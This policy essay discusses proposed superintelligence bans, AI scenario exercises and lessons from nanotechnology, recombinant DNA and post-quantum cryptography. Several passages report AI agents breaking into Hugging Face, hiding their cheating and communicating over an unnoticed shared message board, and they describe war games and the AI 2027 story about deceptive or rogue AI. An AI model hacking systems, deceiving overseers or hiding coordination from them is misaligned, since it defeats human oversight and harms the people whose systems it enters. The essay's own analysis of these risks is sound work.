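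The first test is narrower than the one in the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, whose "match or exceed" wording would have covered AGI. The later wording still leaves open which people the AI has to beat. On a list of 100 mental tasks, a model might do better than the average adult at 80 but better than the best specialist at only five. It would be an illegal superintelligence if compared with the average adult, but would fall far short if compared with the best specialist. The result also depends on who writes the list, since a list heavy in mathematics and programming would favour today's models and one heavy in negotiation might not.

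The second test avoids that comparison but is hard to apply. Inspectors can't safely check directly whether a system could overthrow humanity, so they would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and experts already disagree about what those imply.

In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar publicly defines superintelligence another way, as AI that has become too powerful for people to control or turn off. This definition is closer to what people fear, but it covers different systems. For example, a fairly unintelligent computer worm can be impossible to recall, while a highly intelligent machine might turn off when told to.

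Some employees of AI companies supported the bill anyway. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both speaking against their employers' apparent commercial interests. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on these dangers, praised the sponsors for raising the subject but wanted a more measured approach.

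### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

The bill also bans precursors to superintelligence, because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of the six.

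The first listed trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason and Roll Call together identify four more: getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the proposed ban would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the models have two of the banned traits.

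Other evidence largely supports the objection. The July agents broke into Hugging Face, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they tried to hide their cheating, which is deception by any ordinary definition. AI research is a closer case. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, but Anthropic's lawyers could cite Tadepalli's lower estimate and argue that its models don't automate research, since people still plan it. A court would then have to decide how much acceleration counts as great. Winning that argument would help Anthropic little if its models could also hack, because a model needs only one of the traits to qualify.

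The word "possess" greatly widens the ban, because if a model that anyone can download has one of the traits, everyone with a copy might be breaking the law. The bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so it matters a great deal whether a university laboratory can tell in advance which models are legal.

*Reason*'s objection that the bill bans systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is less convincing. Governments also restrict explosives because of the harm they could do. A stronger objection is that the bill doesn't distinguish mild from severe forms of a trait. A chatbot that tells a white lie to a test user and one that systematically misleads its safety inspectors both deceive humans, but only the second kind of deception is a good reason to shut a system down.

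Neither sponsor appears to have answered Reason directly. When they introduced the bill, Casar said that it wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. That addresses fears about the pause, which covers only large models, more than the objection about precursors. Under their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests a better reply. A company might then be able to fix a model instead of destroying it, although a flat ban on possessing the model leaves little time for that.

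Sanders and Casar might also accept the objection. They think the best current models are already too dangerous to develop further without a regulator, and readers who agree may be glad that the bill covers them. But then calling the bill a ban on superintelligence is misleading, because voters who hear that name will probably think of a future machine they can give up without losing anything, rather than a program they already use at work.

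### Writing superintelligence into law

Other legislators have relied less on the word "superintelligence". In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, companies that deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, which today's agents arguably can.

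That wording is as loose as anything in the Sanders bill, but mistakes would matter less. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would have to draw up options, "including potential nationalization", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A mistaken finding would lead to a premature report on nationalisation that Congress could ignore, whereas under the Sanders bill it could put somebody in prison.

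In Britain, ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Campaigners can collect signatures for a ban without saying exactly what it covers, but to draft a bill they have to choose a definition, which some of their supporters may disagree with.

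Casar has moved towards a narrower target. The day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on it should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Recursive self-improvement is something companies do, so inspectors could look for it in their records and ask which experiments AI chose, ran and judged without a person, and how much computing power they used.

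The ban's scope would still be hard to define. AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, so a law banning all AI help with AI research would stop ordinary programming there. If the law banned only research done without human involvement, a company could get around it by paying someone to approve each step without reading it. A workable rule would probably need a limit that a regulator could revise, such as a maximum share of large experiments that start without a person's informed approval. But when asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

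### How much depended on superintelligence

The Manhattan-style programme and the permanent ban depend most on the idea of superintelligence. A country has little reason to launch a crash programme to be first with a technology that rivals will match within months, and nobody would permanently outlaw a machine they thought impossible. The bill's pause and new department depend on the idea less. The July break-in alone could justify a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous project, though perhaps not a halt to every large training run at once.

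Trump opposed regulation before he took an interest in the word "superintelligence", and the June restrictions would have made sense to officials who had never heard it. Superintelligence was therefore not the reason for those restrictions, the only American policy discussed here that took models away from their users. The harm came from secrecy. Customers lost tools they depended on for nearly three weeks, and other developers had no published standard showing them how to avoid the same treatment. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

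In the Sanders bill, by contrast, the framing probably did make the drafting worse. Legislators worried about hacking would have asked how much hacking ability is too much and how to measure it. Sanders and Casar set out to stop superintelligence, and since almost any useful ability "could lead to" it, they had no clear basis for leaving any ability out. Congress could remove most of this problem by deleting "could lead to", setting a test threshold for each trait, and letting the new department license, under strict conditions, systems that exceed it. Developers would then know what the law required, whereas Anthropic did not on 12 June.

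## Scenario exercises and war games

A rehearsal of the June export controls might have shown American officials that Anthropic would cut off its American customers as well as its foreign ones. Scenario exercises, which resemble war games, are meant to reveal such problems early. Several organisations now run exercises about AGI or superintelligence for people in government.

### How an exercise runs

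The best-documented examples come from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour crisis exercise, held over two months from spring 2025.

Between 10 and 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players need no preparation, and each represents an assigned department but doesn't have to imitate its real head. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that has otherwise hardly changed.

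In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action drafted by their fictional staff, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking control of factories. No one knows why. The players make new recommendations and then look back at their earlier ones. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from all four runs.

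| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If an AI agent had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government could hardly confront China and seek its help at the same time. Players in every run also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they doubted that the government could do it, partly because it would need help from the companies that make and operate them. They also wanted to counterattack the AI agents, and their suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre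 to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, they discussed what to ask of the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines.

Some of these results follow from the script. Players could hardly avoid asking who was to blame, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity and then asked how to respond without it. The designers also chose to emphasise loss of control, so the exercise can't show how likely that is. The players' more useful conclusion was that the United States had no adequate plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, but those 17 were well placed to judge whether such a plan existed.

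Smith and colleagues expect American AGI policy to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for officials to make most of the rules in advance. This reason to prepare differs from the lead-time argument, since a response plan can be useful even if nobody can agree on what law to pass.

### Different crises, similar requests

RAND has used the format widely. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since put the total in the hundreds.

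*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded a successful AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Real governments create the same conflict when they treat AI mainly as a prize. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the ministers lost whatever influence they had gained by funding the first one.

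These officials spent a lot of time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, so they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. They also wanted their own experts to evaluate models, because in the exercise they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks.

Although the American crisis involved rogue AI and the European one involved human criminals, both groups asked for well-protected infrastructure, experts who could assess a model, and better ways to work with other governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) adds disease surveillance to the list. A government can justify nearly all of these measures without believing in superintelligence, though a method for counterattacking an AI agent is harder to justify without that belief.

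Scenario exercises suit sudden attacks better than slow harms. A faulty benefits system might reject eligible people for three years without producing a crisis that a committee could discuss in two turns of a game. Critics fear that present harms will be neglected, and exercises in which ministers rehearse only emergencies could contribute to this. Designers could avoid the problem by including a scenario in which the first sign of trouble is a growing number of appeals.

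Intelligence Rising, another game, has players act as political leaders and heads of technology companies who develop AI over several decades. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. They conclude that AI races are destabilising and that cooperation between countries is crucial to preventing catastrophe. Many people who study AI risk already thought this, and facilitators' impressions are weak evidence that the games would have exposed the error if they were wrong. The organisers have surveyed players before and after the game, but the results are still to be published, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game is based.

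Canada's government has taken part more directly. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, the most famous AI scenario, began as a written story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on more than a dozen table-top exercises with hundreds of people.

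In the story, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and by late 2027 the company has evidence that its newest system is deceiving it. In one ending, the company races on for fear of China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems that people can understand better. Kokotajlo and colleagues added the second ending to show how things could go well from roughly the same starting point.

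The *AI 2027* scenario has since become a tabletop exercise. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing for a session in Montréal, describes a game that starts in January 2028, when a company has built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take roles such as the US government, China, the company's leaders and its safety team, and play month by month. According to a participant's account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the version they played assumed that AI would advance as fast as in *AI 2027*. Such a game can explore how governments might react to rapid progress, but it can't show whether progress will be rapid. The exercise evidently impressed this participant, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on players in general.

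Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a spring 2025 interview, he did not rule out a pause in AI development but worried that China would keep developing AI during one. Having a vice president consider the question was an achievement for a small nonprofit. But there is no public evidence that reading the scenario led him to change any policy, and his administration continued to promote the race with China.

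*The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes how Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, became angry when one of the scenario's creators moved his forecast to a later date. Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". The creators have since moved their forecasts earlier again, but an official who felt misled may no longer pay attention to them.

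Readers may reject the specific dates and details in a story. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran experiments in which people wrote about their own lives in an imagined future. They found that a fixed 14-month wait for a medical appointment helped participants picture the problem but also gave them a specific claim to reject. *AI 2027* did the same on a larger scale by putting a year in its title.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* explains, however, that supporters of detailed scenarios value them because they force critics to identify the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both are right, and the sceptics' point has been tested.

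### Why a detailed story can seem likely

A story can never be more probable than any one of its parts, but people often judge it to be. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although both events could happen only if the suspension did. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

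The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a path to uncontrolled superintelligence has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Adding a theft by Chinese spies, a leak to a newspaper and a close committee vote, each with a 70% chance, makes the story more gripping but lowers its probability to about 11%.

Superintelligence could also escape control without the theft, the leak or the vote, and by routes nobody has thought of, so its overall chance of escaping could be higher than 11%. If those other routes added ten percentage points to the original 33%, the overall chance would be 43%. Marcus could therefore be right that *AI 2027* is an improbable story but wrong if he concluded that its outcome is improbable.

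Tversky and Kahneman also argue that people underestimate the probability of outcomes that could happen in many separate ways, each unlikely by itself. An official who has played through one vivid disaster may therefore worry too much about that one and too little about others. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible. A ministry can use exercises to find gaps in its plans and estimate probabilities by other means.

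### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

American and French government agencies began using scenario planning in the 1950s. Shell made it famous by responding well to the oil crisis of 1973. *Polyscene (2026)*, a paper on automating the method, notes that Shell's scenarios ranged from oil producers restricting supply to a future with no crisis. Shell's success is weak evidence that scenario planning works, because case studies rarely cover companies that prepared for the wrong future.

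Experiments on scenario planning have had mixed results. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that the method reduced framing bias among 252 graduate management students. Framing bias means choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently, so the result has some relevance to superintelligence framing, but people who frame AI differently usually disagree about the facts as well. In the laboratory study *Overcoming strategic persistence*, imagining several scenarios helped players of a strategy game give up an approach that had stopped working. Scenarios made business students less sure of their forecasts in one older study, but made psychology students more sure in another.

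The most relevant study, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), used experts and real decisions. The researchers ran workshops at three American transport agencies that were planning up to 30 years ahead. In two of the workshops, experts judged investments such as roads and rail lines before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and again after hearing about several.

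At an ocean port, experts who studied a single scenario tended to change their judgements of investments to fit it. Overall, 47% of changed judgements became more favourable to the investment, but the figure was 63% for investments that looked useful in the scenario the expert had studied. For investments that looked wasteful in it, 69% of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their judgements about half as often as the average. On this evidence, a minister who has played only the Robot Insurgency exercise will probably favour measures that seemed useful in it.

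Using several scenarios, by contrast, hardly changed average confidence at the port, which went from 81.1% to 81.4%, so the exercise did not reduce overconfidence. But at a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50%, and support grew for the more flexible kinds, which Collingridge favored.

The result is less firm than it looks. The statistical test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although only 27 experts made them. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the change might have come from spending a day with knowledgeable colleagues. Phadnis and colleagues measured whether judgements changed, not whether they improved, which could take decades to find out for roads with a 30-year life.

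The lesson for AI is to use several scenarios that differ in more than the type of disaster. Shell's scenarios included a future without a crisis. A similar set for AI would include one in which superintelligence arrives in 2028, one in which AI remains a powerful but ordinary technology for decades, and one in which progress stalls after governments have spent heavily on data centres. Officials could then look for measures that help in all three.

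### Rehearsals and the events of 2026

RAND deserves some credit for designing an exercise about AI agents attacking other people's systems, an idea many officials would have thought far-fetched a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident was far milder than RAND's scenario, in which agents took over factories.

The incident also began differently from RAND's exercise, in which players start with a disaster that everyone can see and an expert who briefs them honestly. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months the models OpenAI was training had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in. The first failure was therefore that OpenAI didn't notice the problem, and an exercise that opens with a briefing can't test whether players would notice one.

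Most of what RAND's players asked for would not have helped with this break-in. Backup power systems and a way to switch off robots are useful after a devastating attack, but this case needed ordinary security and better supervision of a test inside a company. The European officials were closer to what was needed when they asked for developers to share information regularly with governments. RAND published their request on 1 July, too late for anyone to act on it before the break-in.

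There is no public evidence that any government used a prepared plan for such an incident in July, whether from an exercise or otherwise. Plans for slowing AI development were also unfinished. That month, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to pace development deliberately. Anthropic supported the letter and its chief executive signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The AI Futures Project thought the US government could already require American companies to slow down with little setup time. The June export controls suggest that the government could act that quickly, but they also show what can go wrong when officials improvise.

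No published study shows that an AI scenario exercise improved a policy. Some exercises may still have led to valuable changes that would never appear in a journal, such as a civil servant fixing an emergency contact list after a RAND session. The organisers have run enough exercises to find out more. They could ask each department, a year after it took part, which of the missing plans it had written, and compare the answers with those of similar departments that had not taken part.

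RAND has proposed a smaller improvement, in which some players in future runs may receive the tools that earlier players asked for, such as a quick way to identify an attacker. If players with a tool still can't agree on a response, the government should hesitate before paying for it. This would test the recommendations inside the game, though players might find the imaginary tools more reliable than real ones would be.

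### Six weeks or three days?

Modelling can also give decision-makers a numerical estimate to dispute. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In December, the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

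A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how 42 days could shrink so much. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company might later make up 80% of the lost time. If it also has only a 30% chance of reaching the dangerous capabilities before any rival, the expected postponement is 42 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about two and a half days. Someone who thinks Anthropic would make up only half the time and has a 60% chance of being first would get nearly 13 days. People with these two estimates could see that they disagree about both numbers, and could look for evidence on how quickly companies recover from delays.

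The estimate deserves some caution. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, and in July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, so a finding that one company's pause achieves little suits its argument. Only weeks earlier, METR's report had also differed sharply from what the project's model predicted. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that one company pausing one kind of work delays the whole field by much less than the length of the pause.

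Days of delay also don't fully measure what the pause achieves. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop thieves from copying its next model, the pause could be well worth it even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only three days.

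## Lessons from earlier technologies

Enough time has passed to judge some real decisions about speculative technologies, whereas a scenario exercise ends before anyone learns whether the players chose well. Nanotechnology, genetic engineering and quantum computing each led people to fear something that did not yet exist. People's responses ranged from a chapter in an official report to a worldwide pause in research.

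### Grey goo and nanoparticles

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would position reactive molecules precisely to build objects, including copies of themselves. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that self-copying machines able to feed on living things might destroy the biosphere within days, an outcome that became known as "grey goo".

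Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Smalley answered in December 2003 that cells need water and can make only a limited range of materials, and he accused Drexler of scaring children.

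That month President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, nearly all of it for ordinary research. But the act also required officials to consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity, and called for an expert study that would cover self-replicating machines. American law therefore included something close to superintelligence more than 20 years before the Sanders bill, and its inclusion did little harm. The experts reported in 2006 that nobody could yet predict how well Drexler's kind of manufacturing would work, and recommended funding experiments that might answer the question.

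In early 2003 the campaign group ETC Group demanded a moratorium on new nanomaterials, and newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-replicating machines could spread out of control. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their July 2004 report found no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future, and concentrated on particles that manufacturers were already making.

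Small particles can be dangerous because they have so much surface area for their volume. Cutting a cube into smaller cubes with sides a hundredth as long raises the total surface area a hundredfold, so a substance that is harmless in a lump may react with the body as a fine powder. The two academies wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and industry to keep them out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. The concern was reasonable. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, and the European Union later made cosmetics companies list nanomaterials on their labels.

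In Britain, speculation seems to have prompted work on a real hazard instead of displacing it. The evidence is circumstantial, because ETC Group had complained about toxic particles as well as runaway machines, and the complaint about particles might have been enough. Later events count more strongly against the distraction hypothesis. In 2007 the government's science advisers complained that it was funding too little research on toxicity, but the academies had dismissed grey goo nearly three years earlier, so fear of it is unlikely to have been the reason.

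### "If and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that his colleagues were wasting their time on imaginary technologies. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) described how an argument can begin with a mere possibility and end with a duty. One of its examples concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if we could ever make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, although nobody has done anything to make immortality more likely.

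Much of the writing about superintelligence invites the same mistake. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a conditional statement that might be true even if nobody can build superintelligence. A reader who accepts it still has to decide how likely superintelligence is to be built.

Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource. Nordmann and Rip (2009) developed the point in *Mind the gap revisited*. Within six years, nanoethics had gained its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, and they thought most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists worried about the privacy of people whose thoughts a machine might one day read, but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also change a patient's mood or personality. Nordmann and Rip also thought that ethicists who discussed the grandest promises made those promises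 more credible, which is similar to the complaint that warnings about AI advertise it. They gave examples of neglected subjects but did not count how much of the literature was speculative. Their evidence also concerns only ethicists, so it is weak evidence of what toxicologists or ministers were doing.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that a rule against speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance just when they were choosing a direction, and would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called speculation a red herring and said people should give their attention to whatever does the most good, which sometimes means preparing for a very unlikely event because it would do so much harm. Nordmann and Rip cited her and answered that such arguments leave out what else ethicists could do with their time. But Roache's standard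 already accounts for this, since it favors an hour on brain stimulation over an hour on mind-reading machines if the first would do more good. The two sides differ mainly over how likely the distant futures are and how much early thought can improve them.

Nordmann objected to a workshop's forecast about devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. His judgement of its likelihood was right about the date but too dismissive of the direction of progress. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the workshop suggested that it might match natural speech by 2020. It did not, but in 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had used an implant to produce 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

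Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. This is logically sound, since a possible event can have a probability of one in a billion. But a government that followed this reasoning in 2007 would have ignored human-level AI, which now looks like one of the less far-fetched possibilities he listed.

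Nordmann suggested looking at what current research presupposes, because a vision that funded work relies on already matters in the present. This is a better test than his own sense of what was credible. Grey goo would fail it. Superintelligence might have failed it in 2007 but would pass now that companies are raising enormous sums with the stated aim of building it.

### The biologists' pause

The best-known case of scientists halting their own work began in 1971 with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work after another biologist warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to move genes into bacteria, so many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

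In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had fallen ill and the request had no legal force, but biologists seem to have complied almost universally. It helped that the letter was specific enough for researchers to tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. A developer could not tell from the phrase "precursors to superintelligence" whether a planned project was covered.

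About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They replaced it with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria, bred to die outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments entirely. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into rules for the laboratories it funded.

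Scientists then tested whether the fears behind the rules were justified. In one set of experiments, they gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and several more times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Regulators approved the first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin, in 1982.

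James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it because he thought the danger had been imaginary. His complaint relies on knowledge nobody had in 1974. The pause delayed some research, in a few cases by years, but this did much less harm than an epidemic would have, and the scientists could lift the pause. It was also a good answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since the rules were strict when scientists knew least and were loosened as evidence came in. Under a similar rule for AI, policymakers would specify in advance which test results would loosen or tighten it.

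Critics of Asilomar, including the historian Susan Wright, fault the organisers for confining the meeting to laboratory safety, the part of the problem that experts could solve, and setting aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. The omission was serious because Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Laboratory safety rules could not have affected that programme.

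In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plans for a genetics laboratory and halted the riskier work. It appointed a board of local residents, who questioned scientists for months and then recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra precautions. This outcome is encouraging for critics who want nurses and benefit claimants to help set AI policy, and it may reassure people who fear that the public would ban whatever it does not understand.

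The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments offers only limited support for a voluntary pause in AI. The researchers were mostly academics who knew one another, relied on public grants and had little money at stake. The NIH could stop funding anyone who ignored the rules. AI companies answer to investors and compete with rivals, and no single funder can make them comply.

### Codes that nobody could break yet

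Post-quantum cryptography is the closest of the three cases to planning for superintelligence, because officials began large-scale work to defend against a machine that did not exist. Online banking and private messages rely on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. RSA, a widely used public-key system, is secure only if nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a big enough quantum computer could find them quickly.

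The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the problem when quantum computers were still far too small to break current encryption. Its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2016) warned that many current cryptographic systems would fail "if large-scale quantum computers are ever built". Nordmann distrusted this kind of sentence. But NIST kept the warning conditional, and it had a good reason to act before knowing whether such computers would be built.

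The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the reason as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old codes, and z the years until somebody can break them. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out. In 2018 the US National Academies, as quoted by Slashdot, said that widespread adoption of new codes would probably take at least 20 years. On that estimate, protecting medical records that must stay private for ten years would mean starting at least 30 years before a computer could break the old codes. Such a computer would also threaten encrypted messages sent today, because spies can copy them now and keep them until they can read them.

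NIST held an open competition in which cryptographers proposed new codes and tried to break one another's. In 2022, two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, which had withstood years of scrutiny, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in 2024, eight years after the report.

A public key under the main new standard takes up 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for a common older method, and in 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. But if nobody ever builds a large quantum computer, the new codes will still work, though somewhat more clumsily than the old ones. The plan strengthened the systems at risk without anyone having to ban quantum computers, license physicists or keep the research secret. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same approach for AI.

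### December 2026

A different threat arrived first, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that tests of their unreleased models had led each of them to discover weaknesses in some of the codes that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics.

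The National Security Agency (NSA) had already responded to the news on 2 December, when it told the operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up their move to the new codes. An executive order earlier in the year had brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. The NSA's release credits the discoveries to "Frontier SI companies" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). "SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence", so Trump's renaming of AI has reached at least one agency's documents.

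Neither the companies nor the NSA has said that a plan for one speculative threat helped with another, but the timing supports that inference. If NIST had waited for proof of danger and begun in December 2026, the same eight years of work would have produced standards in 2034. Instead, officials could tell people to speed up installation of something that already existed. British officials have confirmed that the discovery is real, but outsiders cannot yet check how serious the weaknesses are.

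The plan helped mainly because it replaced weak codes, which protects secrets whether the attacker uses a quantum computer, an AI model or a clever idea on paper. A treaty against quantum computers would have left the internet just as exposed to AI in December 2026. For superintelligence, this favours resilience over measures that only make sense against a single threat, although those may still be necessary if nothing else would stop that threat.

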